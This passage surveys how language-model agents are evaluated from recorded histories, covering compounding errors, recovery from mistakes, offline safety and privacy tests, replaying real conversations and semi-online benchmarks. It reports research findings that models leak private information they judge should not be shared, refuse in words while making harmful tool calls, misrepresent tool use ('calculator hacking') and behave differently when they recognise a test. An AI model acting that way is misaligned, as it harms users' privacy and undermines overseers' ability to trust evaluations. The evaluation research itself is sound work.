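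Researchers in imitation learning analyzed this problem long before language-model agents existed. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, π* the expert's way of acting and π the learner's. Let J be the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

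J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square appears because the learner has T chances to make its first error, and in the worst case every later step then goes wrong too. This is an upper limit, and the extra loss is lower on many tasks. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the limit for an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, and adds that the extra loss can never exceed the number of steps. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 4 steps on a 20-step task, but all 100 steps on a 100-step task, where it therefore guarantees nothing.

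Some tasks show this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. If the model always receives the correct previous output and has a 1% error rate, it makes one mistake on average over 100 steps. If the same model continues from its own outputs, their formula gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps.

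The same paper introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a training method that exposes the learner to its own mistakes. The learner acts, and the expert gives the right action for every situation that the learner reaches. These examples join the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. For a learner with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the limit becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

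where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3, the limit for 20 steps and a 1% error rate is 0.6 instead of 4. If the expert cannot repair the error, u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. This is consistent with a result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, that DAgger cannot improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

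A language model has learned from far more than one expert's successful runs, so it may cope better with unfamiliar situations than these limits suggest. But the difference between the two error rates matters for testing as well as training, because a low error rate on recorded histories does not show that the model will make few errors in situations its own actions create.

### Models that read their own mistakes

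Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

The researchers then replaced some of each model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so the length of the history alone could not explain the decline. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those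 answers.

This effect is harder to isolate in real tasks, because hard tasks cause more errors and are also more likely to end in failure. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, first measured the overall association on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history.

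To test whether failed actions cause runs to fail, the researchers paused runs and continued copies of them from the same state with the same number of actions left. They inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the environment into some copies, and neutral text of the same length into others. One failed action early in the run lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for neutral text. Across all versions, failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This effect is much smaller than the original 33-point gap, most of which must have other causes.

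In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested whether a model would correct a wrong value in its own history. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, numbered each record in a long list and made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong value. When a reminder of the correct number preceded each message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. In the recovery model's terms, a was zero, and r was also zero without the reminders. Qwen3-8B would have scored perfectly on a counting test with clean histories.

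Small models can become more likely to repeat an action after it fails. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible actions, the models assigned a probability of 0.06 to a faulty tool call before trying it and 0.54 after its failure appeared in the history. Most of the increase came from the call's text being in the history, which made it easy to copy. Replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase. Deleting the whole failed attempt made exact repeats more common, because the model then faced the same prompt that had produced the error.

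The scaffold affects how well a model recovers from errors, so a recovery rate measured with one scaffold may not apply to another. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same error messages in different parts of the conversation. Putting the error in a new user message while keeping the failed call visible raised success on one tool-use test by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The same change brought no measurable gain on 24 longer tasks that included silent data corruption.

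### A reference action in every state

Most offline tests have reference actions only for the recorded path. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy et al., 2026) used five games in which a program could supply a reference action for any position, including those reached through mistakes. Jev is a commercial model that picks from a list of options and writes no text. At each step, Jev chose a legal action and the game carried it out. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, played the same games without reasoning first.

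The table shows how often each model chose the reference action, followed by its success rate.

| Game | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 17.9% / 35.1% | 22.2% / 54.5% | 11.9% / 6.7% |
| BabyAI-Text (instructions on a grid) | 8.6% / 20.8% | 5.9% / 16.8% | 2.1% / 4.8% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 35.2% / 42.2% | 42.7% / 51.1% | 25.6% / 12.2% |
| Blackjack | 90.0% / 42.6% | 84.9% / 41.2% | 78.1% / 41.1% |
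| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 29.9% / 13.4% | 26.3% / 9.4% | 25.4% / 4.2% |

Within each game, the three models rank in the same order by step accuracy as by success rate, although some of the differences are small. Across games, step accuracy is a poor predictor of success rate. Jev chose the reference action far more often in Blackjack than in TextWorld but had almost the same success rate in both. In ALFWorld, it completed about a third of the games but matched the reference on fewer than a fifth of its steps. This is partly because several actions may be equally good, so agreement with the reference is a lower bound on the quality of the choices.

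Luck also weakens the link between decision accuracy and outcomes. A simple Blackjack rule that never risks going over 21 matched the optimal choice in 68.6% of decisions, compared with 90.0% for Jev, but both won 42.6% of hands.

In BabyAI-Text, one mistake can lead to many more. Jev chose the reference action 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, about three times the rate for random guessing. From the seventh step on, that fell to 7%, worse than random guessing. Jev would often move forward into a wall or an object, see no change and move forward again. 74% of its steps repeated one of the two before them. Some of the decline may be because harder missions last longer and so make up more of the later steps.

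The overall step accuracy of 8.6% therefore counts the same mistake many times. The program that supplied the reference actions never repeated a step in its own runs, so test questions taken from those runs would contain none of these loops. Jev could get a respectable score on a next-step test for its first moves, even though the test didn't measure the loops that ruined most of its missions.

### Exploration, persistence, stopping and cost

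A test question built from a recorded run also removes the need for the agent to explore. In ALFWorld, an agent that has to heat an object must first find it and carry it to the right appliance. Jev got that far in only 9 of 23 heating games. A question that starts just before the heating step would have the object already in place, so it could test whether Jev knew what to do next but not whether it would have reached that point. Qwen explored better than Jev in a TextWorld game about finding a coin, winning 18 of 30 games to Jev's 6.

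Persistence and pointless repetition can look the same at a single step. Retrying a failed web request once is often sensible, but retrying it ten times without changing anything usually isn't. In 21 of the 134 ALFWorld games, Jev took the same action with the same result at least ten times in a row. An agent can also give up too soon, and a single-decision test cannot measure whether it would keep trying different approaches until one worked.

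An item tests the decision to stop or continue at one step, but in a full run the agent can wrongly stop at any step. A model that wrongly stops 2% of the time would score 98% on items drawn from steps where it should continue. At that rate, it would abandon about 55% of tasks that need 40 steps.

Wasted steps accumulate in a similar way. In TextWorld, 31% of Jev's commands were to look around, check its inventory or examine something, even though the prompt already described the room and listed the inventory. One unnecessary check does little harm, but dozens use up the step limit. Slow recovery also uses up steps. If the agent has a 50% chance of returning to the track at each step, a detour lasts two steps on average. If the chance is 10%, it lasts ten.

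### Finding the faulty decision

The result of a full run doesn't always show why an agent failed. All 87 of Jev's failed ALFWorld games ended at the 50-step limit, whether Jev got stuck in a loop or never found the right object. Testing one decision at a time can distinguish such causes.

Deußer and colleagues did this for FrozenLake, where a move can slide the player sideways into a hole. Jev headed right or down, toward the goal, in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, although left or up was an optimal move in 51% of them. Explaining the right strategy in the prompt did not help. The problem largely disappeared when each option listed the squares where the player might land. Jev could choose well between outcomes it was given but could not work them out from the rules, which its 13.4% success rate alone would not have revealed.

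A combined result can hide the cause of a failure. Serval's first scoring program gave each answer only one error label, so when the record number was wrong, the label didn't show whether the rest of the answer was right. Scoring the numbering and arithmetic separately showed that inserting irrelevant text before each step made the numbering fail in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on the arithmetic.

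Single-decision tests can measure some responses to error if the histories they use contain mistakes. Sinha et al. and Gumaan both held a flawed history constant and tested what the model would do next. Such a test covers only the first response to an error, but recovery often takes several steps.

A weakness found this way may not be the main reason full runs fail. The original BabyAI-Text prompt did not explain that moving into an object leaves the player in place, which seemed a likely cause of Jev's loops. When the researchers added this explanation, the success rate rose only from 20.8% to 25.6%, and most of the loops remained.

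## Testing safety decisions from recorded runs

A recorded history can also place a model one step before a harmful act, such as deleting the wrong files or emailing someone's medical details. Ordinary runs may rarely reach such a point, and testers may not want to let a live agent commit the act. An offline test doesn't execute the model's answer, so testers can safely record whether the model proceeds, asks the user or stops.

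### Stopping a run before a risky act

*AURA-Eval* makes single-decision test questions from 157 records in R-Judge, a collection of agent runs with descriptions of their risks. Each step in a record has a thought, an action and an observation of the result. The researchers chose records in which the risk came from ordinary work, not from an attacker.

They cut each record where information about the risk first appears and, in 54 cases, also just before the harmful action. In their smart-home example, some devices are unsafe to switch off, and the early cut tests whether the model recognizes this. The later cut comes after the agent has retrieved a list of devices and tests whether the model leaves the refrigerator and security camera on.

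Language models then edited these histories to change one source of risk at a time, such as the number of people affected, whether the action can be undone or whether anyone can review it first. They also wrote each scenario in two versions, one where the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm and one where it can't, so it has to warn, ask, suggest an alternative or refuse. A model that refused everything would get full marks on a test with only the second version. The final set has 1,249 items, split almost equally between the two versions.

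The tested model writes its next thought and action, and three language models score them by majority vote. These judges rate how fully the tested model recognizes the risk in its thought, classify the action (for example, as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation or refusing) and decide whether the action is safe. In a check on 84 actions, a similar panel of five judges matched the human safety label 79% of the time, so small differences between tested models are hard to interpret.

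| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4% to 7.4% | 26.8% to 40.0% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12.0% to 21.5% | 57.9% to 82.6% |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the design. When an item has no safe way to carry out the request, carrying it out always counts as unsafe, so a model that always complied would show a gap too. The controlled edits are more informative. In 45 of the 86 cases where a model had acted safely, it acted unsafely after an edit removed the chance for someone to review the action. In one scenario, models did not share customers' personal data externally in the original version, but did when the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. Some people would consider advance approval a good reason to proceed, so this result depends partly on what the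 test's designers think a user can authorize.

When Llama-3.1-8B's thought stated the likely harm, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

### Judging an action and taking it

A model that picks the safe option in a multiple-choice question may still act differently when it has to write the action itself. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *PrivacyLens* using 493 simulated runs. In one, an agent helping John write to his manager finds a lunch with a recruiter in his calendar. The researchers removed the final action, sending the message, and tested each model in two ways from the same history. They asked it whether sharing the sensitive information with that recipient would be acceptable, and separately told it to finish the task and checked whether its message revealed the information.

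*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and with images as the sensitive material. The table shows results from both tests.

| Model | Test | Recognized that sharing was wrong | Shared the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PrivacyLens | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | PrivacyLens | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | PrivacyLens | 31.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5 | MPCI-Bench | about 84% | 56.9% |

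Llama-3-8B gave the fewest correct answers but leaked least, partly because some of its messages left out what the user wanted to send. The correct answer to every PrivacyLens question was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. MPCI-Bench avoids this by pairing each inappropriate case with one in which sharing the same image is fine. GPT-5 judged 89.7% of all these cases correctly. This and its other reported scores imply that it wrongly approved about 16% of the inappropriate cases, far fewer than the 56.9% in which it went on to share the image.

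Some of this gap may come from models failing to detect the problem. The question names the sensitive information and the recipient, but a model writing an email has to connect the two itself. With Wang and Zhang's prompt to check privacy norms before acting, Mistral-Large-3 shared 29.6% of the inappropriate images instead of 82.1%, and still shared 92.0% of the appropriate ones. In PrivacyLens, a more general instruction to protect privacy only reduced GPT-4's leak rate from 26.4% to 24.5%.

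Newer models also leak information on the original PrivacyLens runs. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reports a leak rate of 29.4% for GPT-4.5, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports 38.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and 51.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *PrivacyAlign* used GPT-5.5 to detect leaks, while Shao and colleagues used a much smaller model, so the higher rates don't show that models have become worse.

Models' judgments and actions also differ on when to ask permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and then gave them the same scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often when they had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The tasks also hid the proposed action, used a different response format and never mentioned permission, so the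 results don't show which change caused the drop.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Across five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. When a written policy stated what needed permission, the three models tested followed it almost perfectly. Pochampally therefore concludes that the gaps come from ambiguous requests, not from a general inability to follow rules.

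Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for an explanation inside three open models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity while the model judged whether a policy allowed an action. The classifier still did better than chance on activity recorded while the model was choosing an action, so the relevant information was still present. They then altered the activity in a direction that reliably pushed the judgment toward "block". At the main strength they tested, this shifted the model's preference among actions only 1% to 4% as much as an alteration aimed directly at that preference. The judgment and the choice may therefore depend on partly separate processes, although the researchers measured the probabilities of possible tool calls and did not run any tools.

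An agent can also refuse in words while making a harmful tool call, as *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 responses containing substantive tool calls and found that 8.6% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls. A tester who reads only the text would count some of the harmful responses as safe.

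The test is closer to real use when the model writes the final action, but the recorded history still fixes what the agent has read. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt 389 of the PrivacyLens scenarios as live tasks in which the agent had to find the information itself. Without added safeguards, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents never saw about a fifth of the sensitive facts, and they asked clarifying questions in 1.3% to 4.6% of tasks.

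The scaffold also affects how often a model leaks information. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Code and 43.6% with OpenClaw. A leak rate measured on recorded histories may therefore not hold for the same model in a different scaffold.

### Replaying real conversations

Models may behave better when they recognize a test, which would make a safety score too optimistic. OpenAI tries to avoid this by replaying real conversations, a method it first described in December 2025 and evaluated more fully in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, after removing identifying details. They cut a conversation after one of the user's messages and had a new model write a reply to replace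 the older model's. They used the share of new replies that contained a given kind of misconduct to forecast how common it would be after release.

Realistic histories lack many of the clues that reveal a test. When GPT-5.2 classified complete records as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In every group of ordinary tests, including SWE-bench, it labeled at least 98.9% as tests. Its reasoning often mentioned obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

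In tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. AURA-Eval and PrivacyLens rely heavily on simulated environments, so some models may recognize that they are being tested, though a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working.

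OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of behavior rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. For behaviors whose rates had changed little since the previous model, assuming no change was often as accurate as the forecast.

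Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Taking histories from conversations with the older GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4 changed the estimates by at most a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that off-policy histories were a smaller problem than the replay setup as a whole. But the two models are closely related, and the effect could be larger between models that behave very differently.

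Replay can also miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

### Harm that builds up over many steps

A single reply can't show harm that comes from a series of acceptable-looking actions. For example, an agent might send a contractor a patient's age, town and employer in three separate messages. No single message identifies the patient, but the three together might. In a post about long-running models, OpenAI argues that a safety check should also consider the outcome that a sequence of actions is working toward. The company paused internal use of one such model after several incidents and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole trajectories.

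Small risks add up over a run as ordinary errors do, and recovering afterward may not help if the agent has already sent a private document.

These risks are probably not independent. In *AgentCIScope*, repeated runs raised Claude Opus 5's leak rate in Claude Code from 32.5% to 46.0% of tasks. If the runs were independent, just two would have raised it to 54%, so the leaks seem to cluster in certain tasks. A tester who knows only the average rate for single decisions can't work out how many full runs will cause harm.

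### Histories that already contain misconduct

In some histories, the recorded agent has already done something wrong before the cut. An item made from one of these measures how likely a model is to continue the misconduct, but not how likely it is to begin. For a harm that requires both,

P(harm) = P(begins) · P(continues | has begun).

Suppose model A commits a first wrong act in 1% of runs and continues in 40% of those runs, while model B commits one in 20% of runs and continues in 10% of those. Model A then causes the harm in 0.4% of all runs and model B in 2%. A test that starts after the first wrong act would make model A look four times as dangerous, although model B causes the harm five times as often.

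Earlier misconduct can also influence the next decision. The model may copy it, as some models in the experiments on flawed histories repeated a failed call or kept counting from a wrong number. It may instead become more careful, or suspect that it is being tested. To measure the effect, a tester could replace the wrong act with a proper one of similar length and keep the next risk the same. The tester could also attribute the wrong act to a different agent, since a model may respond differently to its own misconduct.

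Replaying old histories can reveal a kind of misconduct in a new model even if the histories contain no examples of it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking in these replays about as often as in real use, even though the behavior first appeared with that model. Errors in forecasting real-use rates were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misconduct most closely tied to agent work as for the other kinds. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no long tasks with tools, so they may not create the situations in which agents misbehave.

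Misconduct in the recorded history also changes what counts as a good answer. If an agent has already sent a file to the wrong person, it should tell the user and try to limit the damage. A score based only on whether the next action causes further harm would be the same for an agent that reports the mistake and one that continues without mentioning it.

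## Tests that mix recorded steps with the model's own

Using a recorded history makes a test cheap to run and repeatable, but the model's choices don't affect what it sees next. Several newer designs keep part of the recording and let the model determine the rest. Some only slightly change what the history shows, while others have the model complete nearly the whole run.

### Keeping the model's reasoning in the history

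Semi-online evaluation, or SOEval, from Qu and colleagues, changes only the history. The model answers the steps of a recorded phone task in order. When its action matches the recorded one, later steps show it its own action and the reasoning behind it. When the actions differ, later steps show the recorded action instead. The history's entry for step t is therefore

(oₜ, âₜ, rₜ) if âₜ = aₜ, and (oₜ, aₜ) otherwise,

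where oₜ is the screen, aₜ the recorded action, âₜ the model's action and rₜ its reasoning.

Suppose the task is to add an alarm for Saturday at 6 a.m.

| Step | Recorded action | Model's action | What later steps show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the alarm tab | Open the alarm tab | The model's action and reasoning |
| 2 | Tap the button for a new alarm | Tap an existing alarm | The recorded tap only |
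| 3 | Set the hour to 6 | Set the hour to 6 | The model's action and reasoning |

At step 3, the model can reread its own plan from step 1. It doesn't have to undo its mistake from step 2, because the form for a new alarm is already open in the recording. It gets two of the three steps right.

Across eight models, SOEval raised the average score on five phone datasets by 0.05 to 3.66 percentage points. Changes on single steps were much larger. Qu and colleagues sampled many answers to each step and measured the share that were correct. For GUI-Owl-7B, this share rose by an average of 45 points on the steps where SOEval helped and fell by 39 on the steps where it hurt. SOEval mostly helped where the model had been unreliable, such as late in tasks that require information from several earlier screens. It tended to hurt on steps where the current screen was enough to decide.

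Qu and colleagues also compared six models' scores with their success rates on AndroidWorld, a live test of phone agents. The rank correlation was 0.77 for SOEval and 0.66 for ordinary offline scoring. But the paper gives two SOEval scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.66 in this comparison and 54.84 in its main results. With the lower score, SOEval's rank correlation is also 0.66. Qu and colleagues describe SOEval as an approximation and not a substitute for live tests.

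### Stopping at the first mismatch

A stricter version came a year earlier. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, proposed a measure called Semi-Online Performance (SOP), which also keeps the model's own actions and reasoning but ends the task at the first mismatch. If the model matches sᵢ of the tᵢ steps in task i before that point, then across N tasks

progress = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ/tᵢ.

The success rate is the share of tasks in which sᵢ = tᵢ, and the SOP score is the average of progress and success rate. In the alarm example, the model would score one-third for progress and fail the task, and its correct third step would not count.

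The SOP score can reveal weaknesses that ordinary step scores miss. On AndroidControl's high-level steps, AgentCPM-GUI-8B scored slightly higher (69.2%) than UI-S1-7B (68.2%), the model that Lu and colleagues trained. But AgentCPM-GUI-8B had a much lower SOP score (13.9 versus 24.4) and a much lower success rate on AndroidWorld (16.4% versus 34.0%).

Lu and colleagues report an R² of 0.934 (a Pearson correlation of 0.97) between SOP and AndroidWorld scores, compared with 0.470 for AndroidControl and 0.398 for GUI Odyssey, another offline phone test. The 0.934 figure appears to cover only some of the models in the paper. Across the nine model versions with scores for SOP, AndroidControl and AndroidWorld in the paper, R² with AndroidWorld is about 0.71 for SOP and 0.50 for AndroidControl. Adding the two versions that have no AndroidControl score lowers SOP's R² to 0.57. One of these, Qwen2.5-VL-32B,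 has nearly the same SOP score as AgentCPM-GUI-8B but almost twice its success rate on AndroidWorld.

SOP still looks better than ordinary step accuracy in this data, but by less than the published figures suggest. UI-S1-7B may also have an advantage on SOP because it was trained on recorded phone tasks under nearly the same rule. SOP accepts only the recorded action, so a sensible alternative ends the task just as a serious mistake does.

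### Scoring a choice by its stored outcome

A builder can avoid relying on a single reference action by trying the alternatives in advance. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents' Last Doubt*, using ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools and talk to a simulated user. They saved the environment at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each kind of action available there. The possible actions were to ask the user a question, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to take the assigned kind of action for one turn, then let it finish the task freely.

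This produced 3,115 outcomes, or about three per decision point. Each has a value

y = s − λc − ηr,

where s is task success, c is the cost of the interaction and r is 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without the required permission. The weights λ and η were both 1. Suppose that searching leads to success at a cost of 0.3, asking the user leads to success at a cost of 0.5, and an irreversible change leads to failure at a cost of 0.2 and breaks the permission rule. The three choices are worth 0.7, 0.5 and −1.2. A tested model only has to pick one, and its score is the average stored value of its picks.

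Unlike a multiple-choice item, this test gives nearly full credit to a choice nearly as good as the best one and penalizes a disastrous choice more than a wasteful one. But the stored outcome depends on the agent that finished the task, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. A stronger model might have succeeded after a choice that led these agents to fail.

The outcomes are also unstable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the whole process with different random seeds, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though they had set the agent to minimize randomness. A test that treated the best stored action as the only correct answer would need a different answer for almost half of these items. The average advantage of their trained action selector over the best single fixed choice was more stable, at 0.0092, 0.0101 and 0.0131 under three sets of outcomes. Running each alternative several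 times would give more reliable values but take proportionally more computation.

Ending the runs early can ruin the values. In a second environment, τ²-bench, Liu and colleagues cut off each run after a fixed number of turns to save computation. The benchmark's scoring program gives zero to any run that doesn't end naturally, and the only runs that did were those that handed the task to a human. An action selector trained on these outcomes chose to hand over the task in all 6,771 test decisions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the scoring and draw no conclusion about the selector.

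The selector's better choices on stored outcomes did not always lead to better full runs. When the selector controlled the agent throughout ToolSandbox tasks, it lowered the average score by 0.071. When it handed back control after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row, the score rose by 0.034. Each stored outcome measures the effect of one forced action followed by the agent's normal behavior, so it doesn't measure the effect of intervening at every step.

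### Updating the steps that remain

In a spreadsheet, a program can immediately work out the effect of any action, so the test can continue from the model's own answer. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (Agrawal, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test autocomplete, in which a model suggests a person's next actions as they work. Public spreadsheets contain no editing history, so the researchers reconstructed how someone might have built 52 of them, in a total of 11,907 steps. They used software to draft each sequence and then corrected it, rewriting 19 of the 52 almost completely.

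After each recorded action, the model suggests zero or more further actions, and a simulated user accepts or rejects them. If the user rejects them, the user carries out the next recorded action. If the user accepts them, the program removes any remaining actions that the suggestion has already completed, adds any needed to undo mistakes, and checks that the remaining actions still produce the finished sheet.

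In one example, the user has three actions left. The model suggests two correct borders and a fill that colors the wrong cell. If the user accepts, one of the original actions remains and the user must also clear the wrong cell. That makes two actions instead of three, so the suggestion saves one action despite its mistake.

The program compares the contents and formatting of the cells, so the order of the actions doesn't matter. The "pip install requests" item needed this kind of rule. The comparison of each cell is still exact, so "USA" and "United States" do not match. For that reason, Agrawal and colleagues call the scores a conservative lower bound in their conference slides.

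The main score is the share of the user's actions that the suggestions save. When models suggested one action at a time, GPT-5 saved 27.4%, or 32.7% with reasoning. A model with only 360 million parameters, trained on similar sequences, saved 26.8%. The difference between this model and GPT-5 without reasoning is too small to interpret, since five runs of GPT-5 ranged from 26.5% to 27.4%.

Agrawal and colleagues also estimated how much of the work was predictable. They let four stronger models make two attempts at every step and counted a change to a cell as predictable if any attempt got it right. By this measure, 68% of the changes were predictable. The figure probably overstates what a single model could achieve, because eight attempts include some lucky guesses, but most next-step tests include no such estimate.

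Errors can accumulate in this test, but the simulated user limits them. It has access to the finished sheet and accepts only suggestions that reduce the remaining work. When it accepted all of GPT-5's suggestions, the total work increased by 19%, and would have increased more if the test had not capped the number of steps. A real user would fall somewhere between these extremes.

The method would be hard to apply to other agent work. Clearing a cell undoes a wrong fill, but if an agent restructures a file partway through a bug fix, no simple rule can rewrite the remaining steps.

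### A recorded start followed by a free run

ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation) gives the model control of almost the whole run. This method, by several of APTBench's authors, made full runs possible for base models. Qin and colleagues start with the first three steps of a post-trained model's run, then have the base model continue by running its own commands in a real environment.

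The prompt looks like a work log. A Markdown heading introduces the model's thinking, and XML tags enclose each command and its output. The model writes its thinking and one command, and generation stops at the tag that closes the command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the log and writes the next heading. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches the 30-step limit.

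The log's format makes a large difference. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 33.0% with this mixture of Markdown and XML, 27.0% with XML alone and 4.3% with JSON, a stricter data format. A base model's score therefore depends partly on how well the tester has chosen a format the model can continue.

The scaffold intervenes in two situations. If the model tries to submit before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a hint that the model should edit at least one. If the model repeats a command without making progress, the scaffold skips the command and suggests a different approach. The second time the model submits without changing a source file, the submission counts as its final answer. The second time it gets stuck repeating a command, the run ends.

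Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on every task. The table shows the models' SWE-bench Verified results with the SWE-agent scaffold, followed by single-attempt results on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and web research (BrowseComp-Plus).

| Base model | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Tasks solved all eight times (of 500) | Terminal-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus |
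|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 | 25.84% | 29.44% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 | 26.69% | 26.31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 | 19.80% | 20.53% |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 | 16.01% | 23.34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 | 13.76% | 17.36% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 | 12.50% | 14.64% |

The range of 7.12% to 37.70% is wide enough to separate most of these models. With the OpenHands scaffold instead, the top two swapped places and so did the bottom two. Base models were also unreliable across repeated runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved about 120 tasks at least once but none in every run.

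### Comparing checkpoints with ASAP

Qin and colleagues also used ASAP to follow one of their own models through five stages of pre-training. Success changed most in the third stage, rising from 10.15% to 27.30%. That stage introduced records of agents at work and extended the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so we can't tell from the results which change mattered more.

The next table compares ASAP with an average of ordinary tests over the last third of each stage.

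| Stage | Change in ASAP success (points) | Change in ordinary test average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General text | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2. Higher-quality text, with questions and instructions | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3. First agent records, longer texts | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4. Still longer texts | +1.10 | −0.13 |

Some of these changes may be noise. If p is the chance of solving a given task, the average of p(1 − p) equals the gain from allowing a second attempt, which was 8.6 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. For a checkpoint of similar ability, randomness between runs alone would give the difference between two scores a standard error of

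√(2 · 0.086 / (8 · 500)) ≈ 0.7 points.

The gain in stage 3 is far larger than that, but the 1.10-point gain in stage 4 is less than two standard errors. ASAP can detect large changes during training, but choosing between data mixes with close scores would need more runs or more tasks.

Complete runs also help a developer tell a model that has only learned the format from one that has started to produce usable patches. During stage 2, the share of turns that the scaffold could read rose from 89% to 99%, but only 36% of runs ended with a usable patch. During stage 3, the share of runs with one rose to 64%.

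The same records measure recovery, which is mostly missing from questions taken from successful runs. The table compares two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
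| Submitted the work explicitly | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.63% | 13.04% | 34.67% | 1.60% |
| Solved the task | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |

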